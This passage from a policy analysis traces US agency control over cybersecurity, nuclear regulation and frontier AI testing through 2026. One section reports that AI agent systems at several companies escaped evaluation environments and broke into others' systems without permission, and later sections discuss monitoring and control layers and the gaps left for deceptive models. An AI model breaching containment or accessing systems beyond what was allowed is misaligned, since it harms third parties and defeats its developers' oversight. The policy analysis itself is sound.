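The NSA has an internal conflict between securing software and exploiting it. When its experts find an unknown flaw in widely used software, they can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign governments that run the software.

Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security, decide together whether the government should disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The NSA runs the group's secretariat. Under rules the White House published in 2017, the officials weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot tell which it usually chooses.

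The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers whom the United States later tied to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NSA was not solely to blame, because many of the victims had not installed the patch, but an earlier warning would have given them years to do so instead of two months.

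There is a reasonable case for keeping spying and cyber defense in one agency. People who break into foreign networks know how attackers think, and few experts can do either job well. In January 2020 the NSA publicly reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft instead of keeping it for spying. Still, a panel that Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended moving the defensive work to a separate agency within the Defense Department. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches in 2016, then set up a distinct cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

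### The price of dividing the work

The US government has mostly responded to cyberattacks by adding offices. Each existing agency had something the others lacked, such as the FBI's power to investigate crimes or the NSA's access to foreign networks, and it was easier to create a new office than to take anything away from the existing agencies. The personnel records case was different because Congress could move one self-contained service to its biggest user.

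Dividing responsibility leaves companies with overlapping rules and makes it hard for the public to tell who failed. After SolarWinds, members of Congress could blame CISA for missing the intruders on civilian networks, the NSA for missing the preparations abroad, or nine agencies for their own security. The Russians had also used servers inside the United States, where the NSA is generally not allowed to look. A single owner might have closed some of these gaps, but it could also have failed. The NSA failed to protect its own hacking tools, and the Pentagon let a worm into its classified networks.

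Dividing responsibility has protected the public's ability to check security standards. If the 1984 directive had survived, the NSA would have had the power to approve every standard for securing government computers, including those used for unclassified work. NIST published a standard with a dangerous weakness, but because the method was public, two people outside the government were able to find the problem within about a year. NIST was then too slow to act on the warning.

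## What happens when one agency both promotes and regulates a technology?

An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote and regulate an industry. The Commerce Department, whose mission is to help American business, would have one if it regulated AI. The best-documented case is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build power plants and decided whether those plants were safe. Congress created the AEC in 1946 after an argument over military control, much like the later one over computer security. It abolished the agency in 1974.

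### Soldiers or civilians

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped draft. The bill would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic research and set severe penalties for breaking its security rules. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not.

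The bill provided for a civilian commission, but military officers could have served on it, and the scientists expected the Army to keep control of their research. They went to Washington to lobby, and TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some even talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. On December 20, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that kept officers from running the commission and encouraged scientists to share information.

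After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions, and Truman signed it on August 1. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the final version "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

### Secret from the moment of creation

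Furry had good reason to be disappointed. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their material, or using that material to generate power. Unlike most government secrets, restricted data was secret as soon as it existed, without an official having to classify it, and it stayed secret until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act also stopped the government from sharing industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

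The rule applied to private citizens too. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after others published similar information.

The AEC was under civilian control, but its work was largely military. The act put "the common defense and security" ahead of every peaceful use. A military officer ran the weapons division, and the War and Navy secretaries could appeal the AEC's decisions on military matters to the President. The AEC owned all the country's fissionable material, the fuel for both bombs and reactors, and no company could build a commercial nuclear power plant. The nuclear stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 1,000 by 1953.

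### A permit before the answers

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, mainly because it feared the Soviet Union would develop it first. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that the law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

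The first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the AEC approved construction by three votes to one.

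The majority responded to the warning by making the permit conditional, so the company had to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the plant. But one of them, Harold Vance, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on so little assurance, and said that waiting might delay "a very important program". In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor and some of its fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped, so both sides could cite the accident as support.

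In 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports on license applications and to hold public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as government accident insurance for the industry. Congressional staff had also considered making a separate agency responsible for safety but advised against it, mostly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people.

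### The cooling tests

The strongest evidence that promotion weakened safety work comes from the late 1960s. Utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and experts realized that if one lost its cooling water, its fuel might melt and break through the building meant to contain it. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would flood the reactor with water. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out whether these systems worked. Its safety staff objected, but the AEC moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which it considered a national priority.

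In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated model of a reactor core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break that had drained the model. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971, before a task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that it said would keep reactors safe.

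The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 144. When the full Idaho test reactor finally ran, emergency cooling worked better than the calculations had predicted, so the AEC may have been right about the danger. But it did not know that in 1971, and its secrecy made its assurances hard to believe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, attacked the interim rules. Its members were astonished to find that many experts at the government's own laboratories shared their doubts, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*.

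Walker and Wellock, both historians at the AEC's successor, are fairly generous to the AEC. They point out that its safety staff imposed requirements that the industry fought, and used cautious assumptions in reviewing designs. The staff were also overwhelmed, because between 1965 and 1970 their number rose by about 50 percent while their caseload rose by about 600 percent. Some of what looked like bias toward industry was probably a shortage of people, though the AEC's leaders had decided how to spend the agency's money.

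### Breaking up the commission

Both the nuclear industry and its critics could support a split, because the critics expected a regulator that would put safety first and the industry expected faster licenses. President Nixon also wanted faster licenses, and he asked for a new licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took the weapons work, the laboratories and about 6,300 employees, more than three times as many as the NRC received. ERDA became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, and some people now propose giving that department oversight of AI.

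The NRC soon faced a major accident of its own. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling during an incident. An inspector noticed this, but for about five months in 1978 his warnings produced no action. He finally took them to two commissioners,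 one week before operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

The NRC does not deserve all the blame for this, since it was four years old and had inherited its staff, its rules and a half-built Three Mile Island from the AEC. After the accident it required better operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study reports of malfunctions.

### The opposite complaint

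By the 2020s, the loudest criticism of the NRC was that it had made reactors too slow and expensive to build. A regulator gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has little reason to accept any risk. Devanney, who supports nuclear power, makes a version of this argument in *TMI Lessons* and thinks reorganizing the agencies does not change these incentives.

Congress addressed part of the complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which directed that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He presented this as what Congress had asked for, although the words he quoted from the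 act do not go that far. The order also set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and called for staff cuts.

Trump's main evidence was that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to finish, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. This comparison makes the NRC look worse than it was. Many of the 133 got their operating licenses from the NRC, which approved more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Utilities had stopped ordering new plants by the end of the 1970s, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. The two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got NRC approval in 2012 but did not open until 2023 and 2024, largely because of construction problems and the bankruptcy of their designer, Westinghouse. Still, the NRC charges applicants by the hour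 for its reviews, which gives it no financial reason to hurry.

The NRC spent much of 2026 carrying out the order. In July it proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October it finished a rule that lets companies use test data from Energy and Defense Department demonstration reactors in their applications. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the demonstration reactor. Another October rule is meant to settle most disputed license hearings within about a year.

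In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC does not have the AEC's full dual mandate, because it does not develop or subsidize reactors. But its staff now have to weigh the benefits of nuclear power when they judge its risks, and to rely more on evidence from the departments that want the reactors built. It is too early for accident records to show any effect.

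### An oil rig and an airliner

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

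Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup. He did not need Congress, because an earlier Secretary had created the agency by order in 1982. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, leasing and safety were split between two new bureaus that still answered to the same assistant secretary. The department also wrote stricter drilling rules, but in 2016 GAO found that the safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the spill.

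The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation but kept all its staff. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators that a contractor had packed wrongly had started a fire in the cargo hold. In February, an FAA office had suggested reviewing from scratch whether the airline was fit to fly, but the agency let it keep flying until June. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. The board had recommended them in 1988, but the FAA had decided that the benefit didn't justify the cost.

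That October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's mission and made safety its highest priority. But the FAA kept a duty to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", which is hard to distinguish from promoting it. The legislators who negotiated the change wrote that they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not expect the change to alter how the FAA worked.

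### Did the splits improve safety?

Nobody can show that separating promotion from regulation made any of these three industries safer, although all three had better records afterward. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and the Gulf had no spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in the next fifteen years. The risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by about 83 percent in the decade to 2008. But disasters like these were already rare, and each split came with other changes. For example, nuclear companies set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island, and airlines got better warning equipment and began sharing safety data. The nuclear record is especially hard to credit to the split because the industry's worst accident came after it.

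A better test is how an agency responds to a warning that would cost the industry money to heed. The AEC overrode its advisory committee in 1956. In 1976, after the split, the same committee asked for more study of possible accidents before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. NRC staff labeled the request a "generic" issue, meaning one that affected many plants, and licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it. The NRC's commissioners had the final say on safety, which the AEC's regulatory staff never had, but that made little difference in this case.

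In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and wanted it to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs. The FAA failed in a similar way with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, more than twenty years after Congress removed promotion from the agency's mission.

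## How has control of frontier AI moved in Washington since 2023?

President Biden made the Commerce Department the government's main contact for companies developing frontier AI. President Trump kept the department's testing center in 2025 but narrowed its purpose, and in 2026 the NSA and the White House took over some of its responsibilities. These changes came through presidential orders, agreements and informal instructions, without a new law. In the summer of 2026, three companies disclosed that AI systems had reached beyond their test environments. The White House responded with a voluntary industry accord and a task force but did not name a lead agency.

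### Commerce becomes industry's main contact

Biden signed his order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to Commerce on their training runs and told NIST to write guidelines for testing models. It also told the Energy Department to develop its own tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

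Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, in London around the time of Britain's AI safety summit, announced the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce placed it inside NIST, which cannot fine or prosecute anyone, so a company took little legal risk by letting the institute test a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies before release, then published reports on how the models handled tasks in biology, hacking and software development.

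In a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, Biden named the institute the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested, and told it to seek early access to at least two frontier models within 180 days. He assigned classified work to other agencies, with the NSA preparing tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks and the Energy Department covering nuclear and radiological risks. Commerce gained the most from the memorandum, but the NSA's claim to test frontier models for hacking also began with it, 20 months before Trump's order of June 2026.

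### The institute loses the word "safety"

When Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, he ended the requirement that companies report to Commerce, but the memorandum stayed in place. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It put the White House in charge of planning, giving his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan with other White House officials. Cabinet departments would take part only if the science and national security advisers considered them relevant.

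The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign models. Biden had also asked the institute, in his memorandum, to find out whether models could behave maliciously on their own, which is closer to an alignment test, but Lutnick did not include this in his list of priorities.

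The change was smaller in practice than it sounded. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comments on the secure use of AI agents. It also remained industry's main contact, so Commerce kept most of its testing role after the change of president.

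### Mythos and the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine such models before anyone could use them.

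That month, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. Axios gave no reason, but Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage CAISI with him around April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If that account is right, the White House was helping to run CAISI before the public dispute over AI testing began.

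On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's action plan and Lutnick's instructions. Five leading American developers had agreed to let Commerce test their models.

Within days the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold, cited people familiar with the situation who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement conflicted with an order Trump was planning to sign. The Next Web reported that staff had to take the page down without learning why. Both accounts can be true if only CAISI's leaders heard the reason. Gold also reported that CAISI had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. Deleting the notice did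 not cancel the agreements, and partly because of those agreements, much of the industry still considered CAISI the natural agency to deal with.

### Three factions and a canceled signing

The Next Web described three groups competing inside the administration. Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian agency that companies trusted. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing. Aides close to the industry thought almost any formal system would slow American developers down.

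The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, made the most ambitious proposal, a large AI evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. So Lutnick had apparently brought into CAISI's management someone whose staff wanted to move much of CAISI's work to another agency.

Commerce replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if an intelligence agency ran the tests, and that foreign governments would treat the results as a weapon. Officials and industry sources also told Gold that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing, and that only CAISI had the right staff. Those who favored the NSA could point to Mythos, because the NSA understood its most worrying ability better than any standards laboratory did. NIST and the NSA had a similar dispute over computer security in the 1980s, which Congress settled with a statute.

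In 2026 the President decided whether CAISI would get a formal mandate. A draft order would have given it one and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government, according to The Next Web, which cited a text obtained by Axios. Allies of Silicon Valley in the administration said the order would repeat Biden's approach. On May 21 Trump called off the signing at the last minute, saying that the order "could dull America's edge".

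Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that it encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The NSA's director chooses which models the order covers and Commerce's NIST only advises, so Commerce fared much worse than it would have under the May draft. The intelligence agencies gained an important decision but not their evaluation center, and the aides close to industry kept the arrangement voluntary.

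Around this time, the White House also used informal pressure, asking OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version. The White House's request was about as effective at holding back a model as Commerce's legal powers. Both companies objected and later released their models widely.

### Systems that left their test environments

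In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into another organization's system. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In each, a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and then accessed someone else's systems without permission.

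The disclosures describe different degrees of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that models had entered other people's systems. Mascellino says only that a model reached beyond its test environment in Meta's incident, though Gold counts Meta among the companies whose models hacked real systems.

It is harder to establish what the government knew. Neither Mascellino nor Gold names a federal agency that the companies informed before the public found out. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models for testing, which is different from requiring the companies to report when their own tests go wrong. No federal AI rule required such reports. The companies could decide when to speak and how much to say, and an agency that wanted to warn other possible victims depended on that choice.

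The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). After the incidents, all three companies tightened their testing procedures, and OpenAI planned to halt training for several weeks.

These events were an obvious candidate for a focusing event. More than 1,300 senior employees of large technology companies signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to slow AI down, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, compared the mood to the first weeks of COVID-19.

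But the incidents did not clearly fall to one agency. An official who saw them as cyberattacks would probably turn to the NSA or CISA. They also resembled the 2014 and 2015 accidents in which approved laboratories sent out live anthrax, because in both cases the people in charge trusted containment that did not work. Gold similarly notes that laws and protocols govern work with viruses and radioactive material, while AI testing has no equivalent standards. If the main problem was that the models did things their developers had not intended, it was an alignment failure. CAISI was the civilian agency best placed to study that, but the White House had told it in May to step back.

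### The companies agree to police themselves

On September 29, Trump brought industry leaders to the White House, where Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

1. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
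2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company repairs what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This arrangement closely resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But federal law requires the audit of company accounts, and a separate body inspects the auditors. The accord has no such legal requirement or inspection body, and its auditors report to the company's own board. No government agency is part of the process, so the people who first learn that a control has failed have no duty under the accord to tell CAISI or the NSA.

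The accord gives more weight to alignment than the June executive order, which selects models by their cyber capabilities. A company that follows the accord has to check both how well a model can hack and whether it behaves as intended. Government officials chose to define their own task more narrowly than the companies'.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord says laws or regulations may eventually make sense, which leaves room for a stricter system. It creates no legal requirement now, and by November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were complying.

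The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta signed the accord after disclosing an incident of its own but was not one of the five developers with a CAISI agreement in May.

### An order about a word

On the same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that gave federal agencies the term "super intelligence". The order defines the term as the technologies that federal law already calls "artificial intelligence", which include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The term therefore covers both a program that sorts job applications and a model that can break into a company's network.

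The law firm Wiley concluded in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes terminology but not the range of technology that federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms, and the order gives no agency new powers over frontier models.

It did give Kratsios, in his other post as the President's science and technology assistant, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to laws that mention AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The proposal was due on November 28. A new definition could matter far more than the name, because Congress could use it to decide which systems a future agency would oversee. A definition limited to the most capable models would suit a small testing center, while one as broad as the current wording would reach almost every agency and industry.

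The new vocabulary also makes safety documents harder to interpret. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A federal report on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about such a system or an ordinary chatbot.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that State Department and Energy Department pages used both the old and new terms in December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same in most cases. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". On December 4, he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that it needed some care.

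NIST applied the order to its testing center, which became CAISSI. The 2025 renaming had come with new priorities for the staff, but this one left their duties unchanged.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, 2026. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says Clayton will lead it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

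The members named in the two accounts are the Vice President, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, Sacks, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. Neither account mentions Lutnick, Kratsios or Cairncross, although both lists may be incomplete. If Lutnick is not a member, the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models, has no seat on the body that will recommend what the government should do about them.

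The Force has 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for it. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its stated purpose is both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans. This is similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, but the Force does not license an industry or build reactors as the commission did.

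Formally, the Force is a coordinator created by a President, like Tom Ridge's first Office of Homeland Security. Clayton has an advantage over Ridge because he already leads an office that Congress created and funds. But he was new to the post, and his confirmation hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee was only in July. The other members lead agencies with their own interests, and none has to accept the report's conclusions.

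Choosing Clayton still helped the intelligence agencies. The May plan for an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence had failed, but five months later the Director was in charge of deciding the government's role. If the report recommends moving testing to another office, Clayton will have helped decide whether his own gets it. Ferguson's position gives the consumer protection agency a say it did not have in the June order, though the Force's work so far does not show how much he will use it.

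The White House has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on AI risks. The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which issued guidance on corporate compliance. Giella mistakenly credited that guidance to Clayton's group, which has a similar name.

### Who runs the testing center now?

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official mentioned coordination problems. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

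An Associated Press investigation followed on November 8. Published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it cites two former government officials who said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports overlap, but the first describes a plan to move three people, while the second describes a change in whom officials answer to. The center still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

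The center also has no permanent director. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The center still publishes general guidance on testing methods.

Critics fear that White House officials could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. This concern is reasonable because the administration has promised to let companies police themselves, and a bad test result would make that policy look weak. However, the center was always subject to politics. It belonged to a department whose secretary the President can fire at will, and Lutnick had changed its priorities in 2025 without White House help.

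Supporters of the new arrangement expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also end the confusion of the spring, when one part of the administration announced agreements and another had them removed from the website. These benefits depend on Kratsios and Cairncross wanting a strong testing center, and the silence about test results gives little reason to think they do.

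Congress has somewhat better access to Kratsios and Cairncross than it had to Ridge in 2002, because the Senate confirmed both to offices established by law and committees can call them to testify. It would be harder to work out whom to blame if CAISI missed a dangerous ability in a model. Lutnick could say that the White House was directing the work, and the White House could say that the center belonged to Commerce.

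### Which powers moved

The six powers that make up full ownership have moved by different amounts since Biden's memorandum.

| Power | Late 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Commerce, through Biden's reporting requirement | Commerce keeps the underlying legal power but no longer requires the reports |
| Test models | Commerce by agreement, with classified tests at the NSA and Energy | Commerce by agreement; the NSA's director now decides which models the June order covers |
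| Publish or classify results | Commerce published joint reports with Britain | Commerce has stopped publishing reports on particular models; the June order makes cyber assessments classified |
| Stop a release | Commerce, through export controls it had not yet used this way | Commerce, which used them in June 2026 |
| Receive reports of AI incidents | No agency | No agency |
| Fund the work | Congress | Congress |

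Commerce kept most of its legal powers but lost much of its freedom to decide how to use them. It still has the testing agreements, most of the staff who do the testing, and the export controls. The White House gained influence over who leads the center, what the center publishes and whom it may talk to. A later Commerce Secretary could try to take that influence back without asking Congress, because the White House gained it through an invitation and informal instructions.

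The NSA's gain is smaller but more secure, because it is in an executive order that only a President can change. The order also determines which models get the closest attention. A model that deceives its developers but is unremarkable at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, and Trump did not widen the definition after the July incidents.

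## What would defense or intelligence ownership change?

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, already decides which models are covered frontier models. The order that gave it this power is the best guide to how defense or intelligence officials would run the rest of the government's frontier AI work. They would probably test models mainly for their danger as weapons and reliability in military work, and few people outside the government could check the results. They would also tend to describe alignment as keeping a model under its lawful user's control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence of how a department that wants to use a model treats a developer that warns about the model's limits.

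### What the June directives ask for

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of secret tests for comparing models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold for designating a covered frontier model. The Federal Register text requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a model, but not to get their agreement. The order lets Commerce take part only through NIST, a limit that was not in the first draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The change seems to keep the department's export control bureau out of the process.

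Under a voluntary framework in the same section, a company can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation.

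*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, discusses what happens if the 30 days run out while testers and the developer still disagree about a repair. Formally, the developer can go ahead. But developers know that Commerce forced two Anthropic models out of public use in June, before the new testing process existed.

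*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which Trump signed on June 5, covers the AI models the government itself uses. In it, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Those models must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Guidance National Security Presidential Memo NSPM 11*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, adds that agencies must make sure no vendor or adversary can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal approval. The rule treats the company that built a model and a foreign enemy as similar threats to the government's control.

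### The August deadline

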